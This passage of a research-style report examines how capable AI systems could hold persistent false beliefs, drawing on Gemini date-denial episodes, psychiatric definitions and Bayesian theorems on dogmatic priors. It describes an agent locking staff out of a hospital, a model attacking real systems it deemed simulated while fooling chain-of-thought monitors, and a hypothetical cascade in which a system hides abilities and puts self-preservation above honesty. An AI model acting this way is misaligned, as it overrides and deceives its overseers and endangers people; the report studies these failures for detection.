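# Delusion and Loss of Grounding in Highly Capable AI Systems: How They Could Arise and How They Could Be Detected

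## The concern and the terms needed to discuss it

In this report, a delusion is a false belief that guides an AI system's actions and persists despite evidence that the system could recognise as counting against it. A system is grounded when its beliefs and goals change in response to evidence about the world, and a deluded system has lost this grounding. A "belief" here is only a state that the system's reasoning and actions rely on as if some statement were true. These definitions do not depend on whether the system experiences anything.

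An AI system with acceptable goals can still do great harm if it is wrong about the world and evidence cannot correct it. Much of the writing on AI risk is about a different problem, systems with the wrong goals. Suppose a hospital hands the upkeep of its computers to an AI agent whose only goal is to keep them safe, but the agent is certain that the year is 2024 when it is 2026. It takes security updates signed in 2025 for forgeries and removes them. When the staff object and show it a calendar, it concludes that intruders are impersonating the staff and locks them out. Better values would not help here, because the more the agent cares about the hospital, the harder it will resist.

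A real model has denied the date, as in the hypothetical hospital example. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, got early access to Google's model Gemini 3 and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025) recounts the exchange. When Karpathy supplied news articles, images and search results, Gemini 3 accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and described supposed "dead giveaways" in the pictures. The model's training data ended in 2024, and Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he did, it checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

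### Who has raised the risk

The worry is older than today's language models. In *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, Atkinson (2015) looked for machine counterparts of human mental disorders, partly for fun, starting with fictional computers such as HAL 9000. Several of the faults listed there bear directly on delusion. A system near the edge of its competence can be overconfident in a conclusion and then discard the new data that should have corrected it. It can lack "truth maintenance", the ability to retract a conclusion that later information has overturned. And a system that is extremely sceptical of its sensors can end up trusting its own inferences over its observations, which Atkinson called solipsism and compared to a human's detachment from reality. Solipsism becomes dangerous when it weakens the limits that people in authority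 have placed on the machine, as in the case of the hospital agent.

A philosophical version followed in 2017, when Ashrafian reasoned in *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?* that if machines become conscious and rational, they have minds, and minds can become dysfunctional. The safety concern does not depend on machines being conscious. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) pointed out in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* that a robot behaving just like a human could show the same abnormalities whether or not it is conscious. They proposed that engineers treat harmful AI behaviour as a disorder, with diagnosis and treatment. One of their examples is wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal and stops doing the task the signal was meant to measure. They describe this as potentially delusional as well as addictive.

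The most prominent person to raise the risk is Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists ways an AI could become destructive without seeking power as such. It could "draw bizarre epistemic conclusions", such as that it is in a video game and wins by defeating all other players, meaning humanity. It could also develop a personality in training that would count as psychotic or paranoid in a human. Amodei argues that models already show many strange behaviours that nobody intended, that some fraction of such behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and that some fraction of those will be destructive. He adds that the argument doesn't depend on a specific story about how this happens. The argument is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, though it includes no estimate of either fraction.

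Two papers from 2025 try to make the idea more precise. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* warns that an agent with a computational analogue of paranoia could refuse to cooperate or sabotage its objectives. It also argues that earlier studies had not shown psychopathology in AI, because they had largely prompted models to write anxious or depressed text or to act out panic and addiction in simulations. Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* catalogues 32 AI dysfunctions, including mistaking fictional scenarios for the truth. It reserves the word "pathology" for persistent patterns, not isolated errors, and stresses that the psychiatric language is an analogy.

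### Where an agent could hold a belief

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result and writes again. In the runs that Anthropic (2026) examined after four security incidents, the loop repeated with no human turn in between. A false belief about the date could be in any of several parts of this system, and the remedy depends on which part.

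A model's weights are the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts. They hold most of its general knowledge and normally stay fixed while people use the model. One reply in *Time craziness from the past* (2025), a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, explains that, as a result, the model treats every later day as the day its training stopped. A model without newer information therefore starts from an old date. In statistics, this starting point is called its prior, the probability it gives to each possibility before seeing any evidence.

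The context is everything the model can read at a given step, including its own earlier reasoning and actions. Developers can put today's date in the standing instructions at the top of the context, and the model then has to reconcile that date with what its weights suggest. It does some of this in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) describes a case where this went wrong. Gemini 3 had been asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent AI news, and its instructions gave the correct date, but it reasoned that it must treat the material as "a purely fictional scenario". Once a model writes such a sentence, the sentence becomes part of the context, and the model reads it alongside the evidence at later steps.

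Tools are the main route to correction because they bring in fresh evidence, but they work only if the agent calls them and accepts the result. The user who started the forum thread gave Gemini 2.5 a plugin for reading web pages and sent it to a site that displays the date. The model replied that it had read the page and that the page gave May 2024, when the real date was 29 March 2025. Either the plugin returned outdated content or the model made up the result, and the user could not tell which from the reply.

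Mistaken beliefs can also become harder to detect in long runs. When the context fills up, the agent replaces it with a summary so that it can keep working, a step known as compaction. The summary could keep a mistaken conclusion ("the dates are part of the exercise") and drop the search results that contradicted it. It could also leave out the mistake and keep the results.

Finally, reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. It changes the model's weights, and may teach the model a way of interpreting evidence more than any particular fact. In a comment under *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a post about the same date problem, a reader guesses that training a model to resist attackers, who try to hijack it with odd claims about its situation, might also teach it to distrust odd claims that are true. Nobody in the discussion tested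 this idea.

### Telling delusion from its neighbours

An agent that assumes the year is 2024 because it has not been told the date is merely ignorant, and it updates when told. A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces in passing and that nothing else depends on. For example, the model might put the wrong year on a letter and fix it on request.

A model's apology is poor evidence that its belief has changed. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), another forum thread, the model's reasoning described some dates as far in the future and attributed them to the user's system clock. When the user asked about this, the model immediately apologised for "a complete error", but the same reply still placed 3 April 2025 about a year in the future.

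An agent is lying about the date only if it has the right date and gives a different one for a purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome, and distinguishes it from error and hallucination. The paper recommends telling these cases apart by changing the circumstances and observing how the behavior changes. For example, a dog might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doubts it, it has probably learned a trick and has no theory about what the owner thinks. Applied to the date, this test should show a lying agent changing its story when the audience or the payoff changes, and still using the true date where that serves its purpose.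 A deluded agent would use the wrong date even when unobserved, for instance by scheduling its own work for 2024.

A model that gives the right date in one conversation and the wrong date in another has not necessarily lied in the second. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes. They add that, in the worst case, there may be no definite answer to what a current language model believes. This is a good reason to define delusion by how a system responds to evidence, which outsiders can test.

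In role-play, the agent denies the date because the scene calls for it and stops when the scene ends. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes Gemini 3 doing the reverse, playing along with true information that it treated as fiction. The model was asked ordinary questions in February 2026 with search results available. In its reasoning, it took the news for "alternate reality or satire" and decided to answer as if the data were real. Its answers were mostly reasonable.

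An agent with misaligned goals might know the date but deny it, for example so that it can keep working after its licence has expired. Better evidence would not change its answer, because it already knows the date. Cases between this and delusion are harder to classify. Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for reading evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. Rationalisation is similar, and means building a justification for an action that was chosen for other reasons. In both, the system's goal helps produce its belief, or at least the belief it states, so a system can be misaligned and deluded at once.

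By these standards, neither of the main Gemini 3 episodes is a complete delusion. In the Karpathy episode, the model acted on its belief, even accusing him, but dropped it once it could search for itself, and distrusting pictures from a stranger is not foolish. In the February 2026 episode, it had much better evidence and still reasoned that it was inside a fiction, but the belief mostly used up time and computing without changing the answers. The hospital agent is ready to act on its belief, as in the first episode, and resists evidence against it, as in the second.

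### From a false belief to a catastrophe

Most false beliefs do not last, because acting on them fails. An agent with the wrong date tries to book a meeting for a day that has passed and gets an error message. The beliefs to fear are those that lead an agent to interpret the error as supporting evidence. For example, a model that believes it is being tested can treat any news story, certificate or angry human as part of the test. When Gemini 3's prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, its reasoning counted this as further evidence that someone was testing it.

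Such a belief can become harder to correct during a long run, because each step adds text that assumes it is true, and correcting it means admitting that more of the work was a mistake. The runs that Anthropic examined each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Amodei has in mind tasks that take days or weeks. The damage a false belief does depends on what the system can access. A wrong date in a chat window wastes a few minutes, but Amodei's "powerful AI" can use every interface available to a person working remotely, so it can order materials, direct experiments and control existing robots or laboratory equipment.

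How many copies of a model share a false belief depends on whether the belief is in the weights or in one agent's context. Amodei expects the computers that train a model to be able to run millions of copies of it, at 10 to 100 times human speed. All of those copies would share any error in the weights, so a second copy could not independently check the first. An error in one agent's context stays with that agent unless it writes the error into a message or shared file that others read. *Psychopathia Machinalis* puts this kind of rapid spread between connected systems in one of the two groups of dysfunction it rates most likely to end in catastrophe.

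The remaining safeguard is an overseer, who can come to share the agent's mistake. Developers use monitors, which are separate programs or models that read an agent's transcript or actions and flag or block some of them. Anthropic took new monitors that read the chain of thought after the fact and tested them on the incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems that it called simulated. They would have missed the attack because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor too. Monitors that block actions live did catch the behaviour reliably, so the weakness lies in relying on the agent's own account. A deluded agent would be harder to catch this way than a lying one, because it doesn't risk mixing up two stories and can put all its ability into defending the one it believes.

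### The case that this is ordinary error

A sceptic can explain most of this without the word "delusion". Gemini 3 had no data from 2025 and its search tool was off. The remedy in *Time craziness from the past* was to add a sentence giving the date to the standing instructions. One user showed this working, although another reported that it did not. BusinessGhana concludes that language models are imperfect replicas of the skills of imperfect humans and are best treated as tools. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Even after finding biased reasoning in them, it maintains that they are not a new kind of misalignment and would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport blames the laboratories for "reckless experiments"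 in pursuit of superintelligence and wants them to follow common-sense safety protocols and build useful products.

The sceptics are largely right about where these errors come from. Missing data explains why a model assumes it is 2024, but not why the model claimed to find signs of fakery in the evidence for the correct date, or why, three months later, it still called the news simulated in its reasoning despite having search results and the date in front of it. The failure of correction still needs explaining, and the word "error" obscures it by covering both mistakes that one sentence fixes and mistakes that persist after correction. Newport's complaint is compatible with this, because when a laboratory is careless, the model's own grasp of its situation becomes the last safeguard. The sceptics' strongest argument is about scale, since the Gemini episodes did no serious harm and the catastrophic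 versions remain extrapolation.

Different kinds of evidence can settle different parts of this dispute. Conceptual analysis clarifies what would count as a delusion, and mathematics shows what follows from stated assumptions, but neither shows whether real systems fit those definitions or assumptions. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but in artificial settings. Observations of working agents and studies of single incidents show what has happened but not how often it happens. Training records can help trace a habit to its source. Trials of detection methods cover only the failures their designers thought to include. As Anthropic notes, reading a model's reasoning or questioning it helps only if the model has access to the reasons for its actions and reports them honestly. Researchers can avoid that problem by resampling (re-running the model from a chosen point, often with the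 evidence edited) or by reading its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text), but the results are harder to interpret.

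## What could count as insanity in a non-human mind

Psychiatric definitions of delusion and mental disorder apply only partly to AI systems. Both rely on standards that make sense for people, such as what those around them believe or what a mental mechanism evolved to do.

### How psychiatrists define delusion

The main reference for defining delusions is the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The glossary of its fifth edition defines a delusion as a false belief, based on faulty inference about the outside world, that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof against it and despite what almost everyone else believes. Beliefs that the person's culture ordinarily accepts, such as religious doctrines, do not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) points out that the manual's chapter on schizophrenia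 uses a broader definition, which drops the word "false" and requires only a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence.

Much of the psychiatric definition of delusion comes from Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist who wrote in the early twentieth century. *Understanding delusions* lists his three criteria: the person holds the belief with unusual conviction, logical argument does not change it, and other people can see that its content is absurd or wrong. Jaspers did not think these outward signs captured what a delusion is, and each has counterexamples.

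A belief can be delusional even if it is true. *When Delusion Becomes Reality*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient who was certain for six years that a spouse was unfaithful because of minor clues such as expenses and changes of routine. The belief later proved at least partly correct. The report still finds support for the diagnosis, because the conviction went far beyond the evidence available at the time. On this view, the fault lies in how the person gets from evidence to belief.

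The exemption for shared beliefs is also awkward. The psychologist Max Coltheart asked whether a belief held by everyone in a community could still be delusional. If it could, the exemption leaves out the delusions that nobody in the community will correct.

People barely act on some delusions. In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who believes this of his wife but shows no concern for her and never looks for her. Some philosophers conclude that such states are not beliefs, and may be imaginings that the person mistakes for beliefs. Gemini 3 showed a similar mismatch in February 2026, when it described the news as simulated in its reasoning but mostly treated it as real in its answers.

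Bortolotti, Gunn and Sullivan-Bissett note in *What Makes a Belief Delusional?* that there is no consensus on what causes delusions. Definitions therefore refer to the belief's poor support from evidence and its harm to the person, though defining delusions by their cause would be neater.

### Disorder as harmful dysfunction

A delusion is a symptom, but whether someone who has one is ill is a separate question. The best-known answer comes from Jerome Wakefield, who argues that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* quotes his full definition, which has two requirements. The condition must harm the person by the standards of their culture, and it must result from an internal mechanism's inability to perform its natural function. A mechanism's natural function is the effect that explains why it evolved. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped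 our ancestors survive, so a heart that cannot pump is dysfunctional.

Wakefield's definition of disorder requires both harm and dysfunction. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains that without the harm condition, any departure from a scientific norm could count as an illness, even in someone who is content. Psychiatrists could also diagnose people for behaviour that society merely dislikes if dysfunction were not required. Doing badly at work is not a dysfunction in this sense, since people with nothing wrong with them do it too.

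### What happens when the patient is a machine

The DSM's appeal to "almost everyone else" assumes a population of mostly healthy minds. AI models have no such population, because other models were trained differently and nobody has established that any of them is sane. *Psychopathia Machinalis* presumes a baseline of "normative machine coherence", meaning reliable adherence to intended goals, operating limits and ethical constraints, which makes the developer's intentions the measure of health. A model can depart from those intentions without being wrong about anything, so this baseline does not separate misalignment from delusion.

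Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose comparing a model with an identical copy that did not go through the experience in question. This is possible because a trained model can be copied exactly. Starting the altered model in a fresh conversation then shows whether the change was in the context, in which case it disappears, or in the weights, in which case it persists. The fresh conversation must exclude any summaries or memory files the system wrote for itself, because these are also part of its context. The main limitation is that the comparison cannot reveal faults the model had before the experience, because the copy shares them.

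The concept of natural function applies poorly to AI systems. Training resembles selection in that it keeps whatever raised the score, so a mechanism's function could be defined as what training selected it to do. But suppose training against attackers rewarded a model for distrusting odd claims. If the model then rejects a genuine calendar, its distrust is performing that function, so nothing has malfunctioned. If function is instead defined by what the designers wanted, every unwanted behaviour is a dysfunction, and the term no longer distinguishes a disorder from an ordinary error such as a typo in a configuration file.

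Harm is also a problem, because Wakefield requires harm to the individual who has the condition. The deluded hospital agent from the earlier example harms patients and staff but perhaps not itself, so it may have no disorder in Wakefield's sense. Schulz and Scheuber leave open whether a machine can be harmed, and for that reason treat a state induced in one as at most a model of a process in human illness.

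A system that reasons better than its overseers raises a different difficulty. The hospital agent might have the date right and conclude, from thousands of faint traces in the logs, that an intruder controls a trusted administrator's account. If it locks the account and can't be talked out of its conclusion, though every human who looks at the logs disagrees, it will look deluded by Jaspers's criteria even if it is correct. The staff can't simply defer to it, because a deluded agent would defend itself in the same words. Human disbelief is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent is deluded, and it gets weaker as the agent gets better at the task.

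### Whether models have beliefs at all

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs that can be wrong. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. Knowing any two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions helps us infer the third. This works well for dogs because we know roughly what they want, but a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. In a plain chat, there is also little difference between talking and acting, so we can't compare what the model says with what it does. Agents with tools are easier to interpret because they can act on a mistaken belief as well as state it, for example by booking the wrong day.

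Role-play makes insanity harder to identify in a model. One prompt in an honesty test called MASK casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and has the President ask about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it surrounded the lie with descriptions of its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues told the model to stop role-playing after such prompts, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. But when they told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to get it to drop that identity, although convincing evidence could do it. Telling it "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They conclude that the instruction saying it was Qwen had probably changed what the model believed about itself.

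Gemini was misinformed, not deluded in the sense used here. Its standing instructions were evidence, and a model has few other clues to its own name. Good enough evidence could correct the mistake.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the practical view of belief into a measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions in different forms, including stated probabilities, plain decisions and bets. They then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. This number is the model's degree of belief that, say, a certain player is the werewolf. For a yes-or-no decision the assumed relationship is

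logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are fitted separately for each question. A stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, and the model is evenly split when logit(z) equals −α/β. If a model's answers had no common belief behind them, a value of z inferred from some of the answers would be useless for predicting the rest.

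For highly capable models, the method predicted decisions well. Given two cases with different answers, it ranked them correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were noisier, and their decisions shifted when the researchers reworded the same choice as a bet.

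Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to one running instance of it. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies with the same weights and the same evidence can therefore reach different beliefs because they reasoned differently, so the model has no single settled set of beliefs to diagnose.

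These results justify talking about beliefs in capable models, at least for one-off questions with two possible answers, but they don't show that the beliefs are sound. A thoroughly deluded system could do very well on this test, because its answers and decisions would all follow from the same false belief.

### Attempts at a catalogue

In a 2018 research agenda that included no experiments, Behzadan and colleagues called for a machine equivalent of the DSM, the manual used to diagnose mental disorders. They started from the "four Ds" that clinicians use to identify abnormality: deviance from the norm, distress, dysfunction, and danger to oneself or society. The danger criterion covers the hospital agent, which Wakefield's harm condition may not. They proposed detecting disorders as statistical deviations in behaviour and treating them either by retraining in controlled settings, like behavioural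 therapy, or by manipulating the reward signal, like medication. They also warned that deleting harmful experiences from a system's memory might make it behave worse.

*Psychopathia Machinalis* sorts 32 AI dysfunctions along seven axes, which run from failures of knowing to failures of valuing. Several involve delusion, including "Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection", in which a system builds conspiracy-like stories out of random data, and "Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome", in which a system and its user feed each other's false beliefs. The paper also describes cascades, in which one dysfunction leads to another. In a hypothetical example, a system wrongly connects its own safety shutdowns with certain harmless questions, starts avoiding those questions, hides its ability to answer them, and finally decides that preserving itself matters more than honesty. The example suggests that a false belief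 can end up looking like bad values.

Twelve people applied the categories to 20 short descriptions of real incidents, and on average chose the most popular diagnosis 83.8% of the time. This supports the categories less than it seems to, because each question offered three diagnoses and no option to say that nothing was disordered. The incidents included a caching bug that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, and the faulty trading code that cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Raters can agree on the best label for a caching bug even if the bug is nothing like a mental disorder.

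A third approach is to look for a mechanism. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* adapts the network theory of mental illness, in which symptoms sustain one another: guilt lowers mood, low mood brings hopelessness, and hopelessness deepens the guilt. Such a loop needs neither a body nor conscious experience. The researchers found patterns in the activations of twelve models that matched symptoms of depression and mania. They then had each model answer the same 30 questions in each of 50 rounds. For each question, the model saw only its previous answers to the other 29. During the first 25 rounds, the researchers artificially strengthened one symptom. Related symptoms rose with it, and many stayed high after they stopped. The effect was stronger in larger models.

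A delusion could sustain itself in the same way, with each false statement supporting the next, but the experiment didn't test that. The models may also have learned the loop from text, since clinical writing already links guilt with hopelessness. According to the paper, explanations of this kind either are compatible with its own or match the data less well.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

Critics can fairly object that psychiatric words imply suffering, personality and human causes that nobody has shown to exist in AI systems. Schulz and Scheuber's findings partly support this objection. In an earlier experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and less so after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the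 same texts. All three predicted the rise and the fall, and the approximate size of each. GPT-4 may have had something like anxiety, or it may have continued the text as its training would suggest, and the original experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out the second explanation.

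*Psychopathia Machinalis* defends psychiatric terms for AI in the usual way, as an analogy that gives engineers a vocabulary for persistent patterns of behaviour and helps them anticipate new ones. That is a good reason to borrow the names of human disorders, but not to assume that their causes or treatments carry over. A proposal to treat a model with something like therapy needs separate evidence that the treatment works.

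Whether an AI system is imitating fiction is largely irrelevant to whether it is delusional. An agent that decides it is inside a simulation may be following the plot of science fiction stories, but if it locks the staff out of a hospital, the danger to patients is the same. The origin of the belief matters for repairing the system, but engineers can establish that the system is ignoring evidence without knowing where the belief came from.

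### Comparing a system with its own judgement

The working definition keeps psychiatry's criterion of a fixed false belief, but the standard of comparison is the system's own abilities rather than a healthy population. Such a belief counts only if the system is able to recognise the evidence against it.

To apply it to the agent that thinks it is 2024, testers would collect the evidence the agent has seen about the date, such as certificates, headlines and calendars. They would give this evidence to fresh copies of the same model, without the agent's task or earlier reasoning, and ask what year it is. They would need many copies, since Smolin and Wilder found that instances disagree even in ordinary cases. If nearly all of the copies answer 2026 while the agent keeps scheduling work for 2024, the agent is failing a standard that its own model can meet. Researchers have measured such gaps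 in Claude Mythos 5.

Comparing a model with fresh copies of itself requires no view on natural function or on whether machines can be harmed. It separates delusion from inability, because if a model is too weak to read a certificate, its copies will fail too. It is also fairer to a model that reasons better than the staff. If fresh copies study the same logs and also conclude that an intruder has the administrator's account, the staff's surprise is no sign of delusion. The copies could still all be wrong, so the staff would be wise to check the account by other means.

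Because this definition requires a delusion to be false, it excludes an agent that leaps to a conclusion and happens to be right, though the same habit may later produce a dangerous error. Comparing the agent with fresh copies would still reveal the leap, so testers should record any difference between their beliefs even when the agent is right.

The test can also raise false alarms. The agent may have read something relevant that the testers didn't give the copies. Or the copies may answer the question as if it were a puzzle or a piece of fiction, the problem Smith and colleagues describe. Varying the wording helps with this second problem, and reading beliefs from activations might one day help more.

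The test's most serious gap is that it cannot detect a false belief the system holds in every context. If training had made a model so sure the year was 2024 that every copy explained away every calendar, the agent and the copies would agree and the test would find nothing. Such a model would not be deluded in the working sense, but it would have lost its grounding. This is Coltheart's problem of the deluded community again, with copies in place of neighbours. Testers might get around it by disguising the case, for instance by asking what year a stranger should infer from the same certificates. Otherwise they need an outside judge. A model from another developer would only partly solve the problem, because it has different weights but has learned from much of the same public text. If the false belief came from that text, testers would need to check it directly against the world.

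## Mathematical results on how false beliefs persist

A system can keep a false belief without making a single error in its reasoning. Several theorems show how this happens, and most of them build on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief when evidence comes in:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observation is under one hypothesis with how probable it is under the other.

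Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its world is a simulation. It makes five observations, such as a valid security certificate or an angry email from a stranger, and each is three times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. Each observation divides the odds by 3, so after five they stand at 99/243, or about 0.4 to 1, and the agent thinks the world is probably real. Suppose instead that the agent reasons that a good simulation would include certificates and angry strangers too. It then treats each observation as equally likely in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many such observations it makes.

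An agent that dismisses certificates in this way is still obeying Bayes' rule. If simulations really are that good, it is right to dismiss them, and only its starting odds of 99 to 1 can be criticised. Evidence can correct a belief only if the agent looks where that belief and its alternatives predict different observations.

### A belief the agent never tests

The most striking result concerns AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At every step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a prior probability above zero, usually higher for environments with shorter programs. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, as explained in *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents. It then takes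 the action with the highest expected future reward across all the environments, giving less weight to more distant rewards. No computer could run AIXI exactly. It is useful here because its failures can't be attributed to a lack of intelligence, since it has unlimited computing power and rules out no computable world.

How short a program is depends on the programming language, so there is a different AIXI for every choice of language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice can make the agent stick to almost any behaviour. A policy, in their theorem, is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history, and its value is the future reward the agent expects from following it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take any policy π that a computer could carry out, and any small number ε above zero. Then there is a prior, which they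 call dogmatic, under which the agent's only optimal action is the one π prescribes, for as long as π has a value above ε. The proof is short:

1. Start with an ordinary prior. Averaging the predictions of all environments under this prior gives an overall forecast, ξ.
2. Define one more environment, ν, or "hell". As long as the agent follows π, hell produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ forecasts. From the first departure onwards, it pays 0 forever.
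3. Make a new prior by mixing hell and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. Their shares are 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). Every environment still has a probability above zero.
4. While the agent follows π, hell and ξ give every observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the shares never change.
5. Following π has the same value under hell as under ξ, and that value is above ε. Departing from π earns 0 in hell and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most 0 × 1/(1+ε) + 1 × ε/(1+ε) = ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π.

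With ε = 0.1, hell has a share of 0.909 and the ordinary forecast has the rest. The agent values every departure from its policy at less than 0.091, so it keeps any policy that it expects to earn more than 0.1. A departure might actually earn 1, the highest possible score, but the agent never departs and so never discovers that its belief about departures is false. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike proves a second version in which every environment has its own hellish counterpart, so the result does not depend on treating the forecast ξ as an environment.

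Talking to the agent does not help either. Suppose the hospital agent from the earlier example has locked the staff out and is sure that letting anyone in would lead to disaster. The staff show it calendars and identity cards and promise that nothing bad will happen. As long as the door stays locked, people are just as likely to make such promises in hell as anywhere else, so the agent's odds do not change. Only opening the door would distinguish the hypotheses, and the agent thinks it must not do that.

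The agent does learn to predict whatever it observes. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so comparing its forecasts with events would eventually reveal few errors. It could still perform very badly. If the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it predict only one bit in three correctly, when flipping a coin would get half of them right.

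A system that only predicts recovers from a bad prior, because the evidence it receives does not depend on what it does. On any sequence that a program can generate, an ideal predictor of this kind makes a limited total number of errors, and changing the programming language adds at most a constant to that number. To see why in a simplified case, suppose every hypothesis predicts each bit with certainty, and the predictor chooses the bit with more total probability. Each error rules out hypotheses that held at least half of the probability, so the true hypothesis's probability at least doubles. If it started at 1 in 100, the predictor can make at most six errors, since a seventh doubling would take the probability past 1.

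The dogmatic prior works on agents that plan ahead, because it deters them with the threat of hell, a state in which they never receive reward again. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about its next reward, because the threat then has no effect on it.

Strictly, a dogmatic belief is a loss of grounding rather than a delusion, because the agent never sees evidence it could recognise as counting against the belief.

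### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

AIXI at least gives the truth some chance, provided the world is computable. Other reasoners consider a narrower range of possibilities, and the truth may lie outside it, which statisticians call misspecification. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as data pile up, a misspecified reasoner's beliefs end up within a certain set of hypotheses but need not settle on any of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, gave conditions under which belief gathers around the hypotheses closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

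D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

which is the average evidence per observation that would favour the truth P over the hypothesis Q.

The hypothesis closest to the truth can still be far from it. Suppose a reasoner watching a fair coin considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80%. The divergence is about 0.09 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.22 for the 80% one. If the reasoner starts with even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 30% rise to about 800,000 to 1. More tosses make the reasoner more confident in the 30% hypothesis, even though the coin is fair. Similarly, a model that considered only "it is 2024" and "someone is testing me with made-up news from 2026" would take genuine news from 2026 as strong evidence of a test.

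Misreading a single kind of signal can have the same effect. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) gives an example in which an agent treats a signal as evidence for the wrong state of the world, although that signal is the most common one in the right state. The agent becomes certain of the wrong state. If the agent in the opening illustration had read its five observations backwards, each as 3 to 1 evidence for a simulation, its odds in favour of a simulation would have risen from 99 to 1 to about 24,000 to 1. A different updating rule does better than Bayes' rule in the paper's example but worse when one number in the example changes, so replacing Bayes' rule does not solve the problem in general.

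Things get more complicated when the agent's actions decide which evidence it sees. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that a misspecified agent can then keep experimenting and still hold wrong beliefs, and that these beliefs depend on what it does. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out every possible outcome for the simplest case, with two actions and two hypotheses. Their agent uses Thompson sampling: at each step it picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. When the hypotheses recommend different actions, what happens depends on the evidence each action produces:

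- If each action produces evidence for the hypothesis that recommends it, the agent locks on to one hypothesis, and chance decides which.
- If both actions produce evidence for the same hypothesis, the agent converges on that one.
- If each action produces evidence against the hypothesis that recommends it, the agent swings between the two forever.

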